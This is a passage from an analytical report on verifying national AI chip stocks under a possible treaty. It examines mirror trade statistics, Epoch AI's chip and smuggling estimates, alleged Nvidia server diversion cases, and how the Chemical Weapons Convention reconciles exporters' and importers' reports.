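Economists have used mirror statistics to study evasion they could not observe directly. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. They tested whether the gap was larger for products on which China charged higher import taxes.

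This design accounts for many of the innocent causes of gaps. Freight costs and delays may produce a gap for any product, but there is no obvious reason for them to be worse for highly taxed products. Fisman and Wei found that a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with a 3 percent increase in evasion. Gaps also tended to be larger when closely related products carried lower taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring some goods under a lower-taxed code as well as understating their value.

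The method applies only partly to AI chips. Fisman and Wei had many products with different tax rates, whereas a treaty body would have a handful of codes that mix AI chips with other goods. The treaty body could instead check whether, after the treaty began, gaps grew more in states just below a tier threshold than in states far from one. There might be only five or ten states near a threshold, too few for a reliable statistical result, but a sudden change in one of them would be worth investigating.

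The motives for evading export controls also differ from those for evading tariffs. China's importers had a tax reason to understate their purchases, but the exporters in Hong Kong did not, so the exporters' reports were a good standard of comparison. Most of the main economies that produce and trade computers have abolished tariffs on them under the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, which removes one cause of false import declarations. But someone evading American export controls has a reason to lie to the exporting country's customs office as well. If the seller and the buyer both describe AI servers as ordinary computers, the two reports will match.

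In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), Fisman, Wei and Peter Moustakerski compared other countries' direct exports of each product to mainland China with their exports through Hong Kong. The share sent through Hong Kong rose with China's tariff on the product, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage. After testing other explanations for entrepôt trade, they concluded that evasion accounted for at least part of the pattern, perhaps because some middlemen specialised in it.

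The comparison between routes is the most useful part of this result for chip inspectors. If a country bought most of its servers directly from Taiwan until a licence requirement began, and then bought them through a third country that had no such requirement, inspectors would have reason to ask why. The cause could be innocent, such as a new distributor or a cheaper warehouse. The study found a tendency across many products, and it cannot show whether any particular shipment was unlawful.

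### A shipment from Taiwan through Singapore to Malaysia

Lawful trade could distort a chip account. In a hypothetical example, a Taiwanese company sells 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s, to a distributor in Singapore for $300,000 per server. The distributor keeps 400 for customers in Singapore and sells 600 to a data centre in Malaysia at a markup of 5 percent. Everyone declares everything correctly, and both importing countries record the country of origin.

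| Reporting country | Entry in its statistics | Servers | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Exports to Singapore | 1,000 | 300.0 |
| Singapore | Imports from Taiwan | 1,000 | 301.3 |
| Singapore | Re-exports to Malaysia | 600 | 189.0 |
| Malaysia | Imports from Taiwan | 600 | 189.1 |

The reports for Taiwan and Singapore match, apart from $1.3 million in freight. But Singapore reports sending 600 servers to Malaysia, which reports none from Singapore and 600 from Taiwan that Taiwan never reported sending there. A simple comparison of country pairs would flag two discrepancies, although no server is missing.

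The number of chips inspectors attribute to each country depends on which figures they use. If they used only Taiwan's exports, they would credit Singapore with 8,000 chips and Malaysia with none, when Singapore has 3,200 and Malaysia 4,800. If they added Singapore's re-exports to Malaysia's imports from Taiwan, they would credit Malaysia with 9,600 chips, twice the true number. Malaysia's total imports would give the right number, and inspectors could check it against the exports and re-exports to Malaysia that all other countries report.

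If the 600 servers only changed planes in Singapore, Singapore's statistics would show imports of 400 servers. Taiwan's would still show exports of 1,000 to Singapore if the exporter had named it as the destination. The gap of 600 servers, or 4,800 chips, would look the same as if an importer had failed to declare them. The air waybill gives the final airport and could quickly show which explanation is right, but published statistics do not include it.

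On the real route, published six-digit figures could not separate the AI servers from the ordinary servers and desktop computers that these countries also trade, because code 8471.50 covers them all. A treaty body would need the individual customs declarations behind the totals, including the description of the goods and the name of the company receiving them. It could then match the 600 servers leaving Singapore with the 600 arriving in Malaysia, and ask the data centre's operator to show some of them.

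## Public estimates of chip stocks and smuggling

Researchers outside government cannot see individual customs declarations or suppliers' sales ledgers, but they have tried to work out how many AI chips exist, who owns them and how many have been smuggled into China. Their estimates are the closest so far to a trial of the comparison a treaty would need, although no state has made a declaration that they could be used to check.

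### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates chip sales from that revenue. It splits Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia says when it presents its results. It then divides each part by an average price from press reports and analysts. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Epoch AI estimates the price at $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which implies sales of 262,000 to 333,000 chips.

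Nvidia later gave totals that could be used to test Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the older Hopper generation and 6 million Blackwells by October 2025, not counting China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell separately, so 6 million Blackwells means 3 million chips. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

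That is good for an outside estimate, but it would be a large error in a treaty account. The 460,000 missing Blackwells equal about a million H100e, and the 300,000 extra Hoppers offset less than a third of that. The remaining shortfall of roughly 700,000 H100e is seven times the 100,000 tier threshold used in the earlier examples. The shortfall would be smaller if Nvidia sold more of the slower Blackwell models than Epoch AI assumed.

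The evidence is thinner for other companies. Epoch AI estimates Google's chip numbers from the accounts of its supplier, Broadcom, and Amazon's mainly from a figure Amazon disclosed for its Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gives 90 percent intervals, ranges that should contain the true figure nine times out of ten, and in most of them the top is about twice the bottom. The database does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little while sales are growing fast.

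### Tracing chips to owners and places

The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch AI are H100 equivalents (H100e). In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI compares the same total with the H100e operating at known sites. The number of physical chips is different, because a B200 counts as more than two H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78 percent, to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese companies as a group hold 1.12 million, and other owners, some of them unknown, hold 3.36 million. A treaty that assigned chips by the owner's nationality would not require tracing them to particular Chinese companies, so the untraced part would be about 17 percent.

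Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's chips to buyers by each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11 to about 13 percent because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia products during an AI boom. It attributes all of Google's own chips to Google and all of Huawei's to Chinese companies.

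The method works best when a company publishes physical quantities. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it reported only megawatts, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

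Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. They account for most of the traced share, but tracing their chips does little to show which tier a country belongs in, because the United States would be in the top tier on any count and Epoch AI does not track which countries these companies' chips are in. Countries whose tier might be in doubt are more likely to depend on smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects, which mostly fall into the untraced remainder.

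Satellite images are more helpful for finding where chips are. Epoch AI looks for data centres in news reports and images, then estimates their computing power from building permits and company disclosures. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of the world's chips in identified facilities at 15 percent. That figure probably comes from an early version of Epoch AI's database, which covered 13 large American sites when it was announced in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The share had reached 26 percent by 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100e. By September it was 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

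One site can decide a smaller country's tier. Epoch AI estimated that Oracle's data centre in Batam, Indonesia, grew from 40,000 to 84,000 H100e in the spring of 2026, so that site alone would bring Indonesia close to a threshold of 100,000. A site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, but Epoch AI's data don't list its owner or user. The site puts Malaysia above the threshold if the treaty counts chips by territory, but the data are not enough to determine which country the chips belong to under the other rules.

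Epoch AI has also begun to estimate countries' chip stocks from trade records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database of AI chip imports, updated in November 2026, that draws on customs and domestic production data from around the world. The database is the closest public equivalent of the expected stock a treaty body would calculate.

All these totals also depend on when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but were running only 16 million, assuming installation takes three months. If a treaty did not define what it means to "hold" a chip, a state that honestly declared only its running chips could appear to be hiding a fifth of its stock.

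### Counting smuggled chips as they leave

Nvidia's accounts cannot show how many of its chips ended up in China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It combines two models, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains (diversion) and one of chips on sale inside China (resale). Epoch AI ran both models many times with random values for the uncertain inputs (Monte Carlo simulation).

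The diversion model starts from a list of cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or disappeared. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Three cases of 2,400 to 5,600 chips each | 12,800 | 12,800 |
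| Six cases of about 2,000 chips or fewer | 5,800 | 5,500 |
| **Total given by Epoch AI** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

The rows do not add up exactly because the case figures are rounded. The first two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case reached China, although the indictment explicitly says so only for $510 million. For Megaspeed, it allows any number from zero to 50,000 chips. It then makes a further cut, typically of 20 percent, to account for inaccurate reports.

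The list cannot include smuggling that nobody has discovered. Epoch AI therefore divides what remains by a detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light:

Total smuggled = computing power in the accepted cases ÷ detection rate

The study assumes a median rate of 25 percent and a 90 percent interval from 10 to 80 percent, though one of its notes gives the upper end as 60 percent. The diversion model's median result is 530,000 H100e, which implies that about 130,000 H100e are left after the cuts. The table shows how that amount changes at different detection rates.

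| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

The model's 90 percent interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the top is about nine times the bottom. The assumed detection rates alone differ by a factor of eight. The result therefore depends more on this assumption about undetected cases than on nearly all the work on individual cases.

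Epoch AI had no measured detection rate for chip smuggling, so it drew on research into other offences, which puts detection at about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable but does not narrow the range much, and Epoch AI accepts that the evidence does not show whether the true rate is closer to 10 or 80 percent.

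A single rate for all cases is also questionable. Applied to the Supermicro case, a rate of 25 percent implies that for every scheme of that size in the news, smugglers moved three times as many chips without being reported. Very large schemes need many servers, payments and people, so they are probably easier to discover than small ones. If so, dividing the largest cases by 25 percent gives too high a total. But US officials had put a hold on shipments to the company at the centre of that case long before the public heard of it, and they may be investigating others now.

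### Counting smuggled chips on sale in China

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is not illegal there, so many dealers advertise openly. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI estimates that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer reports gave a number.

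Sales per dealer are much less certain. Epoch AI's range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the US government had stopped sales of the H20. At the geometric midpoints of both ranges, 75 dealers would each sell about 1,560 chips, for a total of about 117,000 a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would raise the total to about 143,000. A few very large dealers could make it far higher. Over both years, the model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

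The two models' estimates roughly agree, as they should, since every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer. But both intervals are so wide that they would probably have overlapped even if one model had been badly wrong.

Epoch AI then averages the two models' random results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, whereas applying the same weighting to the two medians, 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other model, would give less than 615,000. The combined median is higher because both models sometimes produce extremely high totals, which raise the median when the results are averaged.

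Averaging the two models also raises the lower bound of the interval to 290,000, which is higher than either model's own lower bound. But the models' errors are not fully independent, because the same team chose the assumptions for both and relied partly on the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

### Two other estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended it to 2025. Epoch AI compares their results with its own, in thousands and with 90 percent intervals:

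| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136 (17–772) | – | 169 (66–440) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103 (13–599) | – | 159 (64–419) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different chip models. For 2025, Epoch AI counts 30 percent more chips than ChinaTalk, but its H100e figure is 54 percent higher because it assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells. It bases this assumption on the Supermicro indictment and on reports that the B200 was widely available on the Chinese black market.

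The medians are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share figures and methods. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS method, its range for the number of dealers in 2024 and its general range for sales per dealer. If those dealers sold half as much as CNAS assumed, all three estimates would be too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses Epoch AI's method to convert chips into H100e. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria commented on Epoch AI's study, which was sensible but does not make the results more independent. Only the diversion model adds much separate evidence, and its result depends on the detection rate.

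Better evidence probably exists. ChinaTalk hopes the US government has a credible secret estimate. Nvidia's serial-number and support records could also help. Epoch AI's study includes no response from Nvidia.

### What smuggling does to a country's total

Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate in a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That was just over 5 percent of the world total, by the reckoning of Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Rounding it to 1.2 million and adding the smuggling estimate gives:

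| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled (million H100e) | China's total (million H100e) | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of interval | 0.29 | 1.49 | 19% |
| Median | 0.66 | 1.86 | 35% |
| Top of interval | 1.60 | 2.80 | 57% |

None of this affects a tier line at 100,000 H100e, but it would matter for a much higher line. Suppose China declared 1.2 million H100e and the smuggled total followed a skewed bell curve that fits Epoch AI's median and interval. China's real stock would then have about a 94 percent chance of exceeding 1.5 million H100e, a 36 percent chance of exceeding 2 million and a 10 percent chance of exceeding 2.5 million.

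Even the 94 percent falls to about 80 percent when the diversion model is used alone. That might justify asking China for an explanation, but it would be a poor basis for putting a country in a higher tier against its will.

The figure of 1.2 million is uncertain too. Epoch AI attributes about 400,000 H100e of it to Nvidia's official sales. Most of the rest is Huawei's output, which *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The 2025 estimate assumes about 800,000 chips, whereas the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, perhaps because the department counted only chips made entirely in China. The ownership data also assume that Huawei sold everything it made.

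Smuggling also distorts the accounts of the countries the chips pass through. Epoch AI believes most smuggled chips go through server makers or small cloud companies in Asia, where import records may show them arriving but no record shows them leaving. If the missing Megaspeed chips went from Malaysia to China, an account based on Malaysia's imports would be too high by up to 111,000 H100e, more than the 100,000 threshold.

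## Cases in which shipping records and hardware did not match

The alleged smuggling cases behind Epoch AI's estimate are also the best evidence of how reliable records are when someone tries to falsify them. The cases involve companies and individuals accused of evading American export controls, and none concerns a government that misreported its own chips. But the investigators used the kinds of evidence a treaty body would have, including customs data, end-user statements and counts at the destination.

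### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out AI chips from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia to customers including the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, more than half of them Blackwells. Thairath Online takes these figures from a Bloomberg investigation that used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. The figures imply a plausible average price of about $34,000 per chip.

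Nvidia employees who visited Megaspeed's data centres reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells, although customs data implied at least 68,000. Tom's Hardware also describes gaps between the data-centre capacity Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported. Epoch AI's upper limit for the number of missing chips is 50,000, which would leave about 86,000 accounted for. It is cautious about the shortfall, describing it as something Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates".

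Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion. The gap could have several innocent explanations. Chips may have been in storage waiting for a power connection, or at sites that nobody visited. If Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries would have recorded them as imports, so adding the two figures would count them twice. A list of serial numbers would settle most of these questions.

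The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after identifying possible chip diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and local police checked a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. About two years after the investigation began, there is still no public account of where all the chips are.

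The customs figures continue for five months after the "no sell" listing, and another batch of Blackwells reportedly arrived near the end of that period. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies, so its refusal to supply a customer may not stop deliveries.

By late 2026, senior Democrats on two House committees were asking whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. They gave the Commerce Secretary until 1 December to answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear at a House session that day and at a Senate hearing on export controls two days later. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. In its public statement on the case, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

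In a similar case, Singapore's government traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia but did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination (Fortune, 2025). Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips".

### An audit of 2,107 servers

The Super Micro case is better documented. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the charges and the main evidence.

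Prosecutors allege that a South-East Asian company, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on to Chinese buyers. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who identify Company-1 as a Bangkok firm and Alibaba as one of several final customers. The indictment charges neither company.

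The documents agreed with each other. The purchase orders and end-user statements named Company-1, the servers were delivered to it, and leases appeared to show that it had enough data-centre space. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives falsified the papers about its role as end user. If so, the agreement between those papers was very weak evidence that they were accurate, because they were not independent of each other.

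As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. At eight chips each, 2,107 servers would hold about 16,900 chips. If the allegation is true, a treaty inspector who accepted the count would have confirmed the presence of chips that had already left the country.

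The audit may also have covered too few servers. At $300,000 per server, the price in the earlier examples, 2,107 servers would be worth about $630 million, or a quarter of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Company-1 may have made some purchases after the audit and stored others elsewhere. A count can confirm a buyer's whole stock only if inspectors know how many machines to expect and can visit everywhere the buyer keeps them.

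Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, labelled to look like the missing machines. Turning on a random sample of the servers, or reading the identifiers inside their chips, would have been a much harder test to pass.

The published evidence of the deception is surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing replicas, and encrypted messages about quantities and destinations in China. The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported by China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). It therefore lasted more than two years before the charges became public.

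Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his written plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Of the other defendants, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, but Fortune (2026) reports that it has received a grand jury subpoena. Its chief executive has said that the accused deceived the company.

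### The Keelung indictment

In a similar case in Taiwan, sellers required buyers of Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to be on an approved list and document the end use. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site. Prosecutors in Keelung allege that Flying Tiger Technology obtained 130 servers despite these checks and that 74 of them reached China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the fullest account.

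Flying Tiger was on the approved list and had named a data centre for the servers, and an Nvidia manager reported the inspection as complete, so the records were consistent with each other. But the data centre lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, and prosecutors allege that the defendants knew this. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. According to TNW (2026), prosecutors say the inspection took place but was staged. The Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the site and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there.

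Prosecutors also said, when announcing the first detentions in May 2026, that the suspects had misstated both the goods and the destination on an export declaration (Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*). Of the 74 servers, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly to China and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwan's trade statistics could therefore have been wrong about both what left the country and where it went.

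In February 2025 the suspects began looking for a way to resell servers, which they planned to export that July. Investigators searched 12 places in May 2026, about ten months after the planned start, and seized 50 servers, along with phones, computers and account books. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. Prosecutors initially spoke of more than ten servers shipped to Hong Kong, but by the indictment in August they had traced 74 to China.

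The charges remain allegations. Most are for forgery and breach of trust, because breaking US export controls is not a crime in Taiwan (The Korea Times, 2026). A treaty body that waited for criminal convictions could therefore wait indefinitely in countries where breaking those controls is legal.

### Valid papers and false buyers

Export documents can also be valid when goods leave the country but become misleading later. In a Los Angeles case described by EconoTimes, shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with papers that appeared valid. Neither destination required a licence at the time. Prosecutors allege that the equipment was meant for China. An inspector checking the export filing against the rules then in force would have found nothing wrong. Only a record from the next stage of the journey could have exposed the problem.

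Smuggled chips sometimes have no export record. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker with a large American business, sold chips to a Texas company called Hao Global in what it calls a "standard U.S. domestic sale". Hao Global's owner had agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, according to his plea agreement, as reported by The Wire China. Lenovo says the buyer falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo's sales ledger would have correctly recorded the chips, the price and the name on the order, but a treaty body relying on it would still have counted the chips in the American total.

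Prosecutors in the wider Houston investigation allege that workers at an American warehouse relabelled Nvidia equipment with an invented brand name. Neither the box nor the papers would then have identified the equipment, so a customs officer would have had to recognise the hardware itself.

Simple checks on the buyer might have raised questions sooner in another case. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in Florida. Prosecutors say the purported buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. Avellar suggests a similar check, in which sellers compare a customer's order with its normal business. This takes little effort, but someone who expects it can choose a more convincing front company.

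### TSMC's dies in Huawei processors

Factory records can also fail to show who ends up with a chip. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US sanctions, but it had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

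TSMC's production log could have been correct in every detail, including the number of dies and the company that ordered them, without showing that Huawei would use them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, later cited government officials who believed that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. If all of them went into working processors, at about 0.32 H100e per die, they would amount to roughly 640,000 H100e.

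This mistake might have done little harm to a treaty that only counts chips by country. Sophgo and Huawei are both Chinese, so inspectors who recognised the dies as AI chips would have added them to the right country's total. If TSMC's customer had been in Singapore, they would have added them to the wrong one. Inspectors could also have missed the dies if Sophgo had described them as parts for another product, because TSMC shipped them before anyone had joined them to high-bandwidth memory.

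If TSMC had put the customer's name beside each die's identifier in the public list of fingerprints that Cankaya proposes, an inspector who found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor could have proved which order it came from. But someone would still have had to obtain the processor and open it.

### Chinese purchase records

Records in China sometimes list chips that foreign sellers had no permission to supply. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts, so a search limited to contracts for AI chips could easily have missed them.

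Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices from China's tax authority, first reported by Bloomberg. According to the invoices, Sharetronic sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to its own subsidiary for $92 million. At eight chips per server, the 308 servers would contain about 2,460 chips. The invoices do not specify which chips, but every version available for those servers was under US export controls at the time.

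An invoice is stronger evidence than a call for bids, which may only show what a buyer wanted. But the Sharetronic sale was between a parent company and its subsidiary, so inspectors could easily count the servers twice. The invoices also do not show where the servers came from.

The quantities are tiny compared with the national smuggling estimates. For a treaty, such records would mainly show that restricted chips were reaching buyers and that the import account was therefore incomplete. They would also be the easiest for a government to withdraw. For example, Beijing could stop publishing procurement notices if a foreign analyst used one to challenge China's declaration.

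### What exposed the gaps

The table compares the cases with enough information on how investigators found the problem. Its entries describe allegations or disputed findings, except for Sun's guilty plea and entries about the contents of a chip.

| Case | What the records showed | What contradicted them | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | At least 136,000 chips imported | Fewer chips at its sites | Unresolved about two years after the inquiry began |
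| Super Micro | Company-1 as the user, and 2,107 servers in an audit | Camera footage and messages | More than two years from the alleged start to charges |
| Keelung | An approved buyer and a completed inspection | Too little space and power at the site, and seized servers | About ten months from the planned exports to the searches |
| TSMC and Huawei | Dies made for Sophgo | A dismantled Huawei processor | Start of the diversion not established |

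Physical evidence did more than shipping papers to expose these gaps, but a count at the destination is not always reliable. In the Super Micro and Keelung cases, people who allegedly took part in the scheme helped to arrange the inspections. The useful physical evidence came from sources they had not prepared or did not control, such as a processor that TechInsights opened itself. Treaty inspectors would therefore need to choose the sites and the sample themselves, and test whether the machines work.

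Insiders allegedly helped the schemes get past company controls, but their messages and testimony also gave investigators information that no shipping document contained. Sun could explain which orders were false and who arranged them, though his agreement gives him a reason to satisfy prosecutors. A treaty body would want to check such testimony against serial numbers or payments before using it to change a state's total.

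Trade records were still necessary to find the Megaspeed gap, because without customs data nobody would have known how many chips to look for. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly $270,000 each, which is close to the price of a single AI server. Trade records can reveal even small diversions like these if a dealer along the way describes the goods accurately.

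### From firms to governments

A smuggler has to make missing servers look present, as Company-1 allegedly did, but a state that understates its stock would have to hide real ones, which replicas would not help it do. Replicas could help a state that overstates its stock to obtain a larger quota. They could also help a state that moves declared chips to a secret site to escape monitoring, but its declared total would still be correct and its tier would not change.

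False buyers are a closer parallel. A government could set up a front company, as private dealers allegedly did, and foreign sellers would have the same trouble finding out who controlled it. The government might hide its role better than a smuggler could, because it could give the company a real office, a licence and a tax history. But if the company bought chips for a hidden data centre in the same country, the seller's records would still attribute the chips to the right state. The government would have to route the purchases through another country to keep the chips out of its expected stock.

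If each of the 74 servers in the Keelung case held eight chips and a B300 counts the same as a B200, the servers added about 1,350 H100e to China's stock. A state that wanted to hide 10,000 H100e would need seven or eight schemes of that size, or one much larger one. More suppliers and shipments would create more chances of discovery, although the state could spread the shipments over several years.

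Governments would also have much more control over the evidence. In Keelung, police could search offices and seize phones. A treaty inspector would probably have no such power, and the declaring state's police might work against the inspector. Data-centre staff who reported a false declaration could face prison for revealing state secrets, whereas Sun may hope to get a lighter sentence by cooperating. A treaty body would therefore probably get less insider evidence from a closed country than investigators got in these cases.

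A state's deception is harder to sustain, though, because it has to last longer. A smuggler only has to deceive inspectors until the goods are sold and the money is safe, whereas a state that hides chips to stay in a lower tier has to repeat the false figure every year, keep the chips supplied with power, spare parts and technicians, and keep the secret through changes of government.

Only discovered cases can be studied, so they cannot show which detection method works best. Suppose 100 companies divert chips. Inspectors visit 20 of them and catch ten, while analysts search trade records for all 100 and also catch ten. Both methods would have the same number of discovered cases, although inspectors caught half of the companies they visited and analysts caught only a tenth of those they checked. To measure the difference, a treaty body would have to record every check it made, including those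 that found nothing, and test its inspectors with discrepancies planted in advance.

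## How earlier treaties compared exporters' and importers' reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons but allows trade in many industrial chemicals that could be used to make them. Exporters and importers must both report this trade. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, compares their reports and counts how many comparisons it makes each year, including those that find nothing wrong.

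### Chemicals that do not match

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, including triethanolamine, a common ingredient in cosmetics. Each year, members declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they imported from and exported to every other country.

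Under the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008), the OPCW records a discrepancy if the two states' figures differ by more than a set threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals. For example, if one state declares exporting 100 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and the other declares importing 75, the OPCW takes no action, but it sends both states a letter if the importer declares 60.

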